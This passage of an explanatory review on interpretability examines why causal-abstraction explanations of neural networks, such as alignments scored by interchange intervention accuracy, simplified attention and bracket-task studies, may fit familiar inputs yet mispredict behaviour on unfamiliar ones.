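The same team also worked in the other direction, starting from circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's neurons and connections that reproduces the behaviour by itself. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. These had 45,543 consistent readings of their neurons as logic gates, an average of about 536 per circuit.

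Some of these explanations differ only in how they are written. In a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas and found perfect alignments for four. An elementary rule of logic converts one of the four into another, and both use the same neurons with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped. The large totals therefore overstate how many distinct mechanisms fit. Other differences are real, such as whether the first or third neuron of a layer represents "A or B", and the two algorithms in the list above compute different intermediate results.

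The ambiguity grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Unequal frequencies of the four inputs during training did not significantly change the number of alignments.

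It is less clear that this matters. Méloux and colleagues note that one could ask only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour and help people control it, and several explanations can meet that standard at once. This seems reasonable on a fully tested set of inputs, because explanations that fit perfectly all predict the same outputs. It becomes a problem when the explanations predict different outputs for an untested input, as in the puzzle, because the score gives no reason to prefer one prediction to the other.

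### Alternative explanations in language models

Researchers have also found alternative explanations in language models, although nobody can list them all. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons for each of a set of two-step questions and tested all 4,096 subsets, using three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. One question, about *The Lion King*, has the intermediate answer "Simba" and the final answer "Scar". Copying the values of the 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, the 12 neurons contained two non-overlapping subsets that were each enough on their own. The effect of the full group carried over to rephrasings of the same question but was much weaker on other questions.

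Even an effect that carries over to new inputs can be misinterpreted. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons of a smaller model to zero, and its preference for the correct capital city fell by 27% on the original questions and 24% on new ones. Yet copying in the neurons' values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because those values were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on the neurons, but there was no sign that they held information about any particular city.

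The choice of inputs can also affect which explanation a search finds. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and has to continue with D. They divided words and word fragments into four bands by how common they were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits differed from band to band, but the models seem to handle rare and common words in similar ways. The connections found for one band usually helped on the others too, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To test whether their method could detect different mechanisms, they trained small networks to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and the method detected the difference.

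This result is encouraging for extrapolation because an explanation found on common words also worked on rare ones. Comparing the circuits' structure would have suggested that it wouldn't, but the result came from running the circuits on the other bands. It may not be general, since *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the alternative circuits in its experiments were not interchangeable when tested this way.

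### Assumptions that would justify extrapolation

Any argument from tested to untested inputs needs an assumption about the network, the inputs or the explanation. The strongest assumptions give exact guarantees but rarely hold for real networks.

Suppose the network, the algorithm and the alignment map are all linear, as in the three-number example. After a swap, the difference between the network's output and the algorithm's is then a constant plus a weighted sum of the six numbers in the base and source inputs, which gives seven unknown coefficients. If the outputs agree on seven suitably varied pairs, all seven coefficients must be zero, and the outputs agree on every pair of inputs, including numbers far outside the tested range. Pairs with y = 0 throughout are never varied enough, because the weights on the two values of y have no effect on them. The linearity assumption is false for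 the altered network that outputs 0 when x is above 9, and for every language model.

A weaker assumption is that success depends only on some known feature of the inputs. This is true of swaps of the first unit in the three-number network, where only the two values of y matter. A researcher who knew this could test one swap for each of the 100 combinations of digits, then calculate IIA for any mixture by weighting the results. Testing only y = 0 would give just one of those 100 results. Joshi and colleagues recommend transportability, a branch of causal inference that studies when an effect measured under one set of conditions can be carried over to another. Researchers who use it must state what they assume stays the same. They can partly check this, for instance by testing whether success rates for the same combination of features are equal in two datasets.

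One can also assume that small changes to the inputs cause only small errors. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2025) start from data collected under a single set of conditions and look for the alignment with the smallest worst-case error over all distributions within a chosen distance of it. Their distance measures how far the inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other, so two distributions can be close without sharing any inputs. If y is always 0 in the old inputs and lies between 0.01 and 0.1 in the new ones, the total variation distance is 1, but the error of a swap in the three-number network is at most 0.1. Felekis and colleagues derive their guarantees for causal models in which each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise, with a linear map between the two levels. They also have to choose the distance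 in advance, and the guarantees don't cover larger shifts.

People mostly have to rely on less formal arguments when a language model faces a new kind of prompt. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a child who can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and then compare the two results. If the child really uses this procedure, it should also work with arrows pointing up or down, as long as the child registers the arrows in a form the same comparison can use. If the child fails with arrows, the original explanation applied at most to a limited domain. Likewise, a network must convert new inputs into the internal form that the algorithm's variable already has.

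They argue that this is more likely if the alignment follows the way the network itself works. Not just any alignment will do, since Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted alignment map can match any algorithm to any network. Geiger and colleagues accept even very contrived alignments as implementations, because these allow control over the network on the inputs they cover, but think such alignments are unlikely to predict anything new. They give more weight to simple algorithms, partly because there is evidence that neural networks tend to learn compact solutions.

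Simplicity doesn't determine whether the model copies x1 or x2, since both explanations are equally simple and both alignments are linear. Knowing the training data might help. If it included (1, 0) with the answer 1, and the model learned to answer correctly, then the model can't be copying x2. If x1 and x2 were always equal in training too, the data gave no reason to rely on one input more than the other, and someone would have to run the model on (1, 0) or inspect its connections.

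## Experiments in which wrong explanations score well

In the puzzle about x1 and x2, a wrong explanation gets a perfect score because the tested inputs don't reveal the mistake. A wrong explanation can also score well because the alignment map is too flexible. The map is supposed to show where the network stores a variable, but a sufficiently complicated map can compute the variable itself. A researcher who looks only at IIA will then attribute the map's computation to the network.

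### A theorem about unrestricted alignment maps

Sutter and colleagues proved that this is possible for any algorithm that gets the task right. Their theorem covers maps that re-express a layer's activations in any invertible way, linear or not. Some such map makes the network and the algorithm agree on every interchange intervention, provided that five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable. This is true of text, and of images whose pixels take finitely many values.
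- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that leads to it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

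None of the five assumptions concerns how the network solves the task, and most are realistic. The second has been proved to hold with probability one for transformers (the type of network behind language models) with random initial weights, if one ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold for language models in practice.

The three-number network can illustrate the proof. Consider an absurd algorithm for adding x, y and z:

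- W = y − xz
- output = W + x + xz + z

The products cancel, so the answer is always right. One can construct a perfect alignment for W, even though nobody would say that a network that adds up three units is computing xz.

1. Describe each activation vector in new coordinates, every one of which identifies the whole input. If the inputs are digits, (1, 2, 3) could become (123, 123, 123).
2. Let the first coordinate stand for W. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), the swap produces (456, 123, 123). No input has this description, because the three coordinates are always equal on real inputs.
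3. The mixed description identifies both inputs, so it determines the algorithm's answer. W is 5 − 24 = −19 on the source, and the base contributes 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, so the answer is −12.
4. The map has to turn the mixed description back into activations. It can use any vector that isn't already taken, so let it use one that adds up to −12, such as (−12.5, 0.5, 0).

The network adds up its units and outputs −12, as the algorithm predicts. There are always enough unused vectors, because only countably many swaps are possible and the set of vectors is uncountable. The map is effectively a lookup table with an entry for every pair of inputs, and the network does only the final addition.

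Filling in this table requires knowing in advance the algorithm's answer for every pair and the network's response to every activation vector. Sutter and colleagues call this "a form of extreme overfitting". Their theorem doesn't imply that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs. They investigated both questions by experiment.

### Untrained networks that appear to follow an algorithm

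Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of alignment map. The simplest uses whole units, the second is the linear map of DAS, and the third is a small invertible neural network trained the same way as DAS. They scored all three on held-out data.

In one task, the network received two pairs of objects and had to output true if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither, and false otherwise. Each object was a list of four random numbers, and the network had three hidden layers of 16 units. Linear maps scored much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which researchers would normally take as a clue to where the network stores the result of each comparison. With the non-linear map, the scores were close to perfect in all three layers. On untrained networks with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

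A related experiment had a known right answer. The network received three pairs of objects and had to say whether the middle pair matched together with at least one of the others. One can compute this in two ways:

- Check whether the first and middle pairs both match, check whether the middle and last pairs both match, and then see whether either check succeeded.
- Check whether the middle pair matches, check whether the first or the last pair matches, and then see whether both checks succeeded.

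Sutter and colleagues trained one network with interchange interventions so that its second layer would follow the first algorithm. With linear maps, the first algorithm scored nearly perfectly at that layer and the second only about 75%. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared. They then trained a network to follow the second algorithm. The first algorithm scored about 65% with linear maps, but both algorithms scored perfectly with non-linear maps. Using non-linear maps thus removed the evidence that linear maps had provided about which algorithm the network used.

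Not every wrong explanation scored well. For the two-pair task they also tried an algorithm that stores only the first object, and its IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. The network seems to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so a perfect alignment should exist, but training the non-linear map did not find one. When they trained the map on 1.28 million interventions, it scored at most 55% on the training data, compared with over 99% when they used only 1,000. A map of this size could apparently memorise a thousand cases but not a million, so a practical search will find less than the theorem suggests.

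Language models gave more striking results. In the indirect object identification task, a model must complete a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. The proposed algorithm uses one internal variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person introduced, then outputs the other person's name. Sutter and colleagues tested it on four models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. All four are very small by current standards, and only the two largest learned the task.

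Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with all four models, including the two that could not do the task. The match was perfect for models of every size when their weights were random, but worse for the two small models after training. The paper suggests that training may have made their activations less varied, leaving the map less information to work with.

The theorem doesn't cover a model that cannot do the task, and such a model can get a perfect score because of how the pairs are chosen. On pairs in which base and source are the same sentence, IIA is just task accuracy. An untrained model would fail many of these pairs, but they rarely occur when a researcher draws pairs at random from a large dataset. On other pairs, the map can produce activations that lead to the right name. Task accuracy is therefore worth reporting next to IIA. If IIA is much higher, the map is probably doing part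 of the task.

Sutter and colleagues also followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. It began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map had a nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint they tested, including the one before training. Linear maps tracked the model's performance much more closely and came close to a perfect match only at the end. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, though Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps also sometimes had an IIA above the model's task accuracy.

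### The test with new names

These scores all come from held-out data. For the language models, Sutter and colleagues made sure no sentence appeared in both the training and test sets, but the same names did. In a further experiment with the 410-million-parameter model and interventions at layer 12, they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on a completely different set.

| Model | Alignment map | New sentences, same names | New sentences, new names |
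|---|---|---|---|
| random weights | non-linear | perfect or nearly so | no alignment found |
| fully trained | non-linear | perfect | perfect |
| fully trained | linear | close to perfect | reasonably high |

The paper's main text makes the general claim that the map fails on new names, but the appendix shows that this is true only of the untrained model. In the trained model, the alignment still holds for new names.

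The difference probably arises because the map has to learn individual names in the untrained model. An untrained transformer still passes on the whole sentence, in a scrambled form. With a million training interventions, a flexible map can learn to recognise particular names in the scrambled activations and to produce activations that make the model output the right one, but this doesn't help with unfamiliar names. A trained model has to handle many names, and the simplest way is to process them all alike. If it represents who is giving in a form that doesn't depend on the name, the map can use that form for new names too. Sutter and colleagues say only that the untrained model's score may depend critically on overlap between the names.

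Both test sets contained only unseen sentences, but the untrained model scored perfectly on one, while the other exposed the problem. An ordinary held-out set therefore doesn't show whether the map relies on something that all the examples share, such as a limited stock of names. To find that out, a researcher has to guess what the map might be relying on and then change that feature in the test examples.

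A test on new items can still fail to expose a wrong explanation. In the task with two pairs of objects, every object was a fresh list of random numbers, so all the test objects were new, yet the non-linear maps still scored over 80% on untrained networks. They presumably learned to recognise matching lists in general, which is possible when the training data cover the space of objects densely. With enough different names in training, a flexible map might also learn to compare names in general and so pass the names test on an untrained model.

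A more reliable procedure is to run the same test on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy also passes, passing is weak evidence about what the trained network has learned. In the Pythia experiment, only the trained model passed, which is evidence that training produced something the alignment uses. It is weaker evidence for the particular algorithm, since Sutter and colleagues tried only one on this task. They also changed only the names, in base and source together, so the experiment does not show what happens with other sentence patterns or when only one of the two sentences has new names.

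### Which alignment maps should count

One response is to allow only linear maps. This rules out the alignment for W in the three-number network. After a linear swap, the network's output is a weighted sum of the six numbers in the base and the source, plus perhaps a constant. The algorithm's answer contains the products xz and x′z′, so no linear map can make the output match that answer on all pairs.

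But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, and a network could store a variable in a form that a linear map cannot isolate. Researchers who allow only linear maps may therefore miss a variable that the network uses, but if they allow every map, almost any algorithm fits. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who trained probes had the same problem, since a powerful probe may learn the task itself, and they never agreed on a solution. Some compared each probe with one trained on meaningless labels, and others reported how accuracy rose with the probe's complexity. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps if there is reason to believe that the network represents the variable linearly.

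Researchers disagree about how often language models use non-linear representations, partly because they use the word "linear" differently. Language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, which Sutter and colleagues count as evidence against linearity. Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, treat such cases as linear features with more than one dimension, since a circle lies in a plane and DAS can swap a plane. They accept a clear counterexample from small recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence one item at a time). When researchers trained such networks to repeat a sequence of symbols, the direction of a vector came to represent the symbol, and its length the position. Geiger and colleagues know of no case where a pretrained large language model represents a causal variable non-linearly. If that remains true,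 linear maps are a sensible default for these models.

Geiger and colleagues disagree that the theorem makes causal abstraction empty. They accept even contrived maps as showing that a network implements an algorithm, but don't expect every such map to help with prediction. One of their examples is a circuit with two internal variables that solves the two-pair task. D1 is 1 if the first pair matches. D2 is the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four objects in one step. The output copies D2, so D1 has no effect on anything.

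An alignment map can nevertheless make this circuit fit the algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results. The map describes the circuit's state by D1 and by whether D1 equals D2, which is true exactly when the second pair matches. Suppose that both pairs match in the base, so D1 and D2 are both 1, and that the first pair doesn't match in the source, so D1 is 0 there. The swap changes D1 to 0 and keeps D2 equal to D1, so D2 also becomes 0. The output is now "no", as the algorithm predicts for one matching pair and one mismatched pair. The swap gives the predicted output for every pair of inputs, so IIA is 100%, although overwriting D1 alone never changes the output.

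On a minimal view of causal explanation, nothing is wrong with this. We can use the map to work out exactly how to manipulate the circuit to get the result the algorithm predicts, and we can change either of the algorithm's variables without disturbing the other. Many people will still feel that the circuit does not really check the pairs separately. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about what makes an explanation good, which includes helping people predict what a system will do after further training.

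Sutter and colleagues also conclude that generalisation should play a crucial role, because it can separate an understanding of the network from memorised patterns in the training data. The two papers therefore disagree mostly about the word "implements". On either view, someone who wants to predict behaviour on new inputs should test the alignment on inputs unlike those used to fit it. Such a test could not rule out the circuit's contrived alignment, which is exact on every input the circuit can receive.

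### Internal states that no input produces

In the proof for W, the swap puts the network into a state that no input would produce. Linear swaps often do this too. For example, the 45-degree alignment for x + y set two units to 1.5 and 2.5, although all the inputs were whole numbers.

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, argued that an "interpretability illusion" can arise even with linear maps. As Sutter and colleagues summarise it, changing a subspace can alter a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, without directly controlling the variable of interest. The illusion combines a disconnected direction, which changes with the variable but has no effect on the output, with a dormant direction, which can affect the output but has the same value on every input.

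A network with one input, x, and three units is enough to show how this works:

- a = x, but the output ignores a (disconnected)
- b = 0 on every input (dormant)
- c = x
- output = c + 2b

The network computes its output, x, through c. If x is 3 in the base and 7 in the source, a swap that replaces x should make the output 7.

| What the swap replaces | a | b | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
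| a alone | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| b alone | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| the 45-degree direction between a and b | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| c alone | 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Swapping a or b alone doesn't change the output, but swapping along the direction halfway between them does. The sum a + b is 3 in the base and 7 in the source, so the swap adds 2 to each of a and b. Since b has a weight of 2, the output rises by 4. Like c, this direction has an IIA of 100% for any values of x. For any weight on b larger than 2, a direction at some other angle between a and b gives the same result, and DAS could find it.

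The two alignments tie on the old inputs, where b is dormant, but they can give different results when b varies. Suppose that b takes other values on some new inputs, and that the algorithm has a second variable B for it, so that its output is X + 2B. Let the base have x = 3 and b = 0, and the source x = 7 and b = 1. Replacing only X should give 7 + 0 = 7. Swapping c gives 7, as it should. For the 45-degree direction, a + b is 3 in the base and 8 in the source, so the swap adds 2.5 to both a and b, and the output is 3 + 5 = 8 instead of 7.

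Wu, Geiger and colleagues responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). Atticus Geiger is also an author of the 2023 paper. According to Sutter and colleagues, the reply argues that the illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating an alignment, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on one's definition of causality.

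The three-number network lends some support to the reply. Its alignment for x + y also relies on states that no input produces, but its predictions are correct for all numbers, and the two units it changes both vary and affect the output in ordinary runs. So an alignment can rely on unnatural states without being wrong. By contrast, b never varies on the old inputs, so it cannot be how the network normally passes on x. Researchers can look for this problem by checking whether the swap works through parts of the network that hardly vary on ordinary inputs.

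### Wrong explanations of systems with a known structure

Unnatural states can also help catch wrong explanations. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested more than thirty measures of explanation quality on ten simulated systems whose structure they knew. The systems include a gas, a population of predators and prey, a gene network, the MOS 6502 microprocessor, and a transformer with weights compiled from a known program. For each system, they wrote a correct high-level model and at least one deliberately wrong one. A good measure should distinguish the correct model from the wrong ones.

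Measures based on outputs alone, on sensitivity to inputs or on information content were unreliable, and measures based on interventions did best. Méloux and colleagues then designed six small cases in which the wrong explanation is especially hard to detect, usually because it predicts the right output as long as nobody intervenes. They compared IIA with a new measure, the causal abstraction error (CAE), which is the average difference between the high-level model's predictions and the system's behavior over a sample of interventions.

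CAE is more demanding than IIA in several respects. It can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs. One version draws the new values from a variable's whole range, including values that don't occur on real inputs. CAE also disturbs the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, to check that they have no influence. The table shows which measures detected the error in each case.

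| Error in the explanation | IIA | CAE without disturbing omitted parts | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| It omits a resource that affects the number of prey | no | no | yes |
| It omits a backup path that becomes active only when two omitted variables differ | no | no | yes |
| It has m = 3x where the system has m = 2x, and a later step compensates | no | yes | yes |
| It says that m affects y, but both depend only on x | yes | yes | yes |
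| It is wrong about a value of M that no input produces | yes | yes | yes |
| It says that m has no effect on y, but it does | no | yes | yes |

The first two cases expose a gap in IIA. An interchange intervention on the explanation's variables leaves everything else as it is, so it won't reveal the influence of an omitted part that is inactive in all the tested runs. The dormant unit b in the earlier example is such a part, and a researcher who disturbed it would see that it can affect the output.

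The third case is less clear-cut. The system computes m = 2x and then adds 3, while the explanation computes m = 3x and then outputs (2/3)m + 3. After a swap, both output 2x′ + 3, where x′ is the source's value. Only a measure that fixes the value of m in advance can tell them apart. If the alignment map may rescale m, the two differ only in the units of m, and a measure that misses this difference is hardly defective.

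Two of the IIA results are surprising. In the fifth case, M could be 0, 1, 2 or 3, but inputs produce only 0 and 2. The system's output switches when M reaches 2, whereas the explanation has it switch at 1, so they disagree only at M = 1. Interchange interventions copy values from real runs, so one would expect IIA to miss this error. In the sixth case, copying m from a source with a different x should change the system's output but not the explanation's, so one would expect IIA to detect the error. The benchmark reports that IIA detected the fifth error and missed the sixth, so its version of IIA probably differs from the usual one in how it draws or applies interventions. One therefore can't safely conclude from the table that published IIA scores would miss four out of six such errors.

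Whether the fifth explanation is wrong depends on its purpose. It predicts the output correctly for every input that sets M to 0 or 2, and would fail only if a new kind of input set M to 1. A researcher can look for such failures before having any inputs that would cause them, by trying values that no known input produces. But in the fifth case, disturbing the omitted parts sometimes pushed the system into the disputed range, which raised the error of the correct explanation too and made the two explanations harder to tell apart.

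For most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a wrong explanation, but rare errors take more. Méloux and colleagues compiled transformers that compute the rank of each item in a list, and paired them with an explanation that is wrong only when the first item is the smallest. This happens in one of every n cases for lists of n different items. The number of interventions needed to detect the error 95% of the time grew in proportion to n, and was about 2.5n by their calculation. An error that affects a share p of the sampled cases takes on the order of 1/p interventions to find, however large the network is.

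The benchmark provides little evidence about learned alignment maps, because Méloux and colleagues built the correct alignments by hand and the only transformers were compiled rather than trained. They also note that CAE scores a given alignment and does not by itself rule out a contrived one that is complicated enough to pass.

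## Small networks: explanations tested on unseen structures

Sutter and colleagues exposed a bad alignment by testing it on new names, but they first had to guess that names mattered. Such guesses are easier with artificial languages made of brackets, because researchers can generate as many sequences as they like, choose which structures a network sees in training, and work out the right answer for any new sequence.

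Two studies of small transformers trained on brackets seem to disagree about what researchers can learn from familiar inputs. In one, simplified versions of a network matched it almost perfectly on familiar structures but much less well on unfamiliar ones. In the other, researchers examined networks running on familiar inputs and predicted fairly well what the networks would do on unfamiliar ones.

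### The bracket task

A bracket sequence is balanced if every bracket closes in the right order. After `([{}`, the next closing bracket must be `]`, because the square bracket is the latest one still open. The depth, which is the number of brackets still open, is 2. Computer scientists call the sets of balanced sequences Dyck languages. With several types of bracket, the usual task is to predict the next symbol, and the hard part is recalling the type of the latest open bracket, which may be far back. With one type, the usual task is to decide whether a whole sequence is balanced.

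A transformer retrieves the earlier bracket through attention. It computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets, and the weights add up to 1. A two-layer network can use its first layer to compute the depth at each position and its second to find the latest opening bracket at the right depth.

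### Simplified networks on new structures

Dan Friedman and co-authors, in work first posted in 2023 and published in 2024, trained two-layer transformers on sequences with 20 types of bracket and a depth of up to 10. They then simplified the attention in three ways:

- Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions along which the keys and queries vary most. They kept a few of these and discarded the rest.
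- Clustering replaces each key or query with the nearest of a small number of typical ones.
- One-hot attention gives all the weight to the best-matching position and none to the others.

Such simplifications are common because people can plot a few dimensions or list a few clusters, then describe what the network seems to be doing. That description is useful only if the simplified network behaves like the original. Friedman et al. measured how often the two made the same predictions on three kinds of sequence. Some had a structure from the training data but different bracket types. For example, `([])` and `{()}` both have two opening brackets followed by two closing brackets. Others had a new structure, and a third group had brackets nested more than 10 levels deep.

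With keys and queries reduced to four dimensions, the simplified network matched nearly all of the original's predictions on seen structures but failed to match many on unseen ones. The original had learned something that applied to new structures, and the simplification removed part of it. Tests on seen structures alone would have given no reason to use more than four dimensions.

One-hot attention had the opposite problem at greater depths, where the simplified network did better than the original. To see how this can happen, suppose the correct bracket's score is 5 higher than every other position's. With 10 other positions, the usual formula gives the correct bracket e⁵ / (e⁵ + 10), or about 94% of the weight. With 200 others, it gives about 43%, so most of the information comes from other positions and the network may answer incorrectly. One-hot attention gives the correct bracket 100%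 in both cases. Someone who relied on the simplified network would therefore expect the original to handle sequences on which the original fails.

Friedman and co-authors also trained networks to complete computer code. The simplified versions again matched the originals less well on programming languages not in the training data. So the gap isn't limited to brackets, although these networks were also very small.

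### Why a simplification inherits the limits of its data

SVD keeps the directions along which activations vary most on a particular set of inputs, so it can drop a direction that affects the output. Suppose that in the three-number network, x and z take each digit equally often, while y is 0 in 95% of inputs and 1 in the rest. The units for x and z each have a variance of 8.25, and the unit for y has a variance of only 0.0475, so keeping two of the three dimensions preserves 99.7% of the variance. The simplified network replaces y with its average, 0.05, and after rounding it outputs x + z. This is right for the 95% of inputs with y = 0 and wrong for the rest. If all the new inputs have y = 1, the agreement falls to zero.

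Clustering has a similar limit. If the typical keys come from sequences no deeper than 10, the key of a bracket at depth 12 is still assigned to one of them, perhaps the one for depth 10. The simplified network then can't distinguish the two depths, even if the original can. Unlike clustering, one-hot attention isn't fitted to data. It matches the original less well at greater depths because it removes the spread of attention. That spread matters little on familiar inputs but may cause the original's errors on deeper ones.

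DAS also fits a subspace to data, so it shares part of this weakness. However, it selects directions that change the output as the algorithm predicts, regardless of how much the data varies along them. In the example, an alignment for x + y that ignored y would fail on swaps between inputs with different values of y, and gradient descent could correct it. DAS may therefore handle rare features better than SVD, but it has no advantage with features that never vary.

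### Predicting which rule a network will follow

Victoria Li and four co-authors (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers with one to three layers to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 round brackets is balanced. They chose the training data so that two rules would both give perfect answers:

- **Equal count:** the sequence has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
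- **Nesting:** in addition, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point.

Every unbalanced training sequence had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so it broke both the equal-count rule and the nesting rule. The unfamiliar test sequences, such as `())(()`, had equal numbers of each but were incorrectly nested. A network that follows the equal-count rule calls them all balanced, and one that follows the nesting rule calls none of them balanced.

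This is the same problem as in the puzzle where x1 always equals x2. The equal-count test and the nesting test give the same result on every familiar sequence, so IIA on those sequences can't show which test's result a part of the network holds.

All the networks classified at least 99% of familiar held-out sequences correctly, but they differed on unfamiliar ones. There, 66 followed the equal-count rule every time. Another 28 matched the nesting rule on at least 90% of sequences, though only three of those matched it on all of them. Eighteen of the one-layer networks classified unfamiliar sequences by whether the first bracket was an opening one. No network used that rule on familiar sequences, where it would often have been wrong. So even a complete list of the rules that fit the familiar data might leave out the one a network uses on new inputs.

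Li and co-authors then tried to predict the rule from attention on familiar inputs. They recorded which earlier positions got the most weight from the end of the sequence, where the network gives its answer. A position is a violation if the closing brackets up to that point outnumber the opening ones, as at the third symbol of `())((`. Some attention heads (separate attention units within a layer) tracked violations on at least 80% of the familiar sequences that had both violations and other positions. Li and co-authors call these hierarchical heads and divide them into two types. A violation-detecting head gives more weight to violations. A sign-matching head gives more weight to violations if the last symbol is one, and to other positions if it isn't.

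The forecast was that a network with at least one hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule. A network counted as following the rule if it agreed with it on more than half of the unfamiliar sequences, which is a lenient threshold. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the rule, but 32% of the networks that followed the rule had no such head.

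The team also fitted predictors on some networks and tested them on others. The table gives the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen network that follows the nesting rule higher than one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance.

| Information used | New networks with familiar training settings | New networks with an unfamiliar training setting |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the network has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
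| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Depth and weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small, strongly influence which rule a network learns. For combinations of these settings already seen, the settings alone gave the best predictions. Looking inside the networks was more useful only when the team held out all networks with one combination of depth and weight decay. The attention patterns therefore carry some information beyond the training settings, though a score of 0.73 leaves many errors. The general statistics, which make no reference to violations, did at least as well as the hierarchical heads, so it is doubtful that the forecast depends on understanding the algorithm.

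### The same forecast in English questions

In a second experiment, 79 six-layer networks learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The networks had the same training settings and differed essentially only in their random seeds, so differences in settings can't explain the results. In the training examples, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary belongs to the relative clause.

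Here the forecast was based on whether a network had a head that attends to the main auxiliary just before the network starts the question. Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76% went on to follow the main-clause rule, and these made up 85% of all the networks that did. By these figures, about 45 of the 59 networks with the head followed the rule, compared with 8 of the 20 without it. About two thirds of all the networks followed the rule, so the head raises the odds only moderately.

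The test also cannot distinguish a head that detects the main auxiliary from one that detects the first auxiliary, because the two are always the same word in familiar sentences. Some of the 59 heads may detect the first auxiliary. The bracket heads are less ambiguous because familiar sequences do contain violations, even though a network can classify those sequences by counting alone.

### Patterns that predict a rule without producing it

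To test whether the networks use these patterns, Li and co-authors forced every head in the bracket networks to attend equally to all earlier positions. Accuracy on familiar sequences fell by only 0.6% on average, but the effects on unfamiliar sequences were much larger. Networks with violation-detecting heads became worse at applying the nesting rule, while those with sign-matching heads became better at it. Both types of head are more common in networks that follow the rule, yet sign-matching heads seem to make networks worse at applying it.

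The researchers had classified these heads by how they behave on unfamiliar sequences, which someone making a forecast could not do. When they classified heads by behaviour on familiar sequences instead, removing either type tended to make nesting worse. One reason the results differ is that a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar sequences became violation-detecting on unfamiliar ones. So in the bracket networks, the heads used for the forecast often seem to support the rule.

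The question networks are a better example of prediction without causation. Removing the heads' attention patterns changed the use of the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point on average, and accuracy on familiar sentences didn't change. This is only weak evidence that the heads play no part because, as Li and co-authors point out, other parts of a network may take over when a mechanism is missing.

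For causal abstraction, the difference between familiar and unfamiliar sequences matters more than whether the forecasts succeeded. Across the bracket networks, an intervention's effect on accuracy for familiar sequences correlated only weakly (0.24) with the same intervention's effect on accuracy for unfamiliar ones. A researcher who tested only familiar sequences would conclude that these attention patterns hardly matter.

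### How far the two studies conflict

Friedman and co-authors evaluated explanations that take the form of a simpler system. They ran the simpler system in place of the network and checked whether it gave the same output on each input. Li and co-authors looked for indicators that distinguish networks that tend to behave one way from those that tend to behave another. These indicators need not explain how any of the networks works. Weight decay is one such indicator, but it does not explain how a network reads brackets.

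We can compare the two standards by treating the nesting rule as a replacement for a network. The network's accuracy on the unfamiliar sequences is then the same as its agreement with the replacement. Li's test counts the forecast as correct if agreement is above 50%, but Friedman's would require agreement close to 100%, which only 28 of the 270 networks approached. A network could therefore pass Li's test and fail Friedman's, because the forecast can be correct even when the rule's output differs from the network's on almost half of the new inputs.

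The findings are compatible, and the disagreement is mostly about which goal to pursue. Friedman and co-authors question whether explanations built with tools like SVD can reliably predict what a model will do in new situations. Li and co-authors think a prediction can be valuable even if the pattern behind it has no causal role. Both studies provide evidence that an explanation's success in tests on familiar inputs is a poor guide to how well it predicts unfamiliar behaviour.

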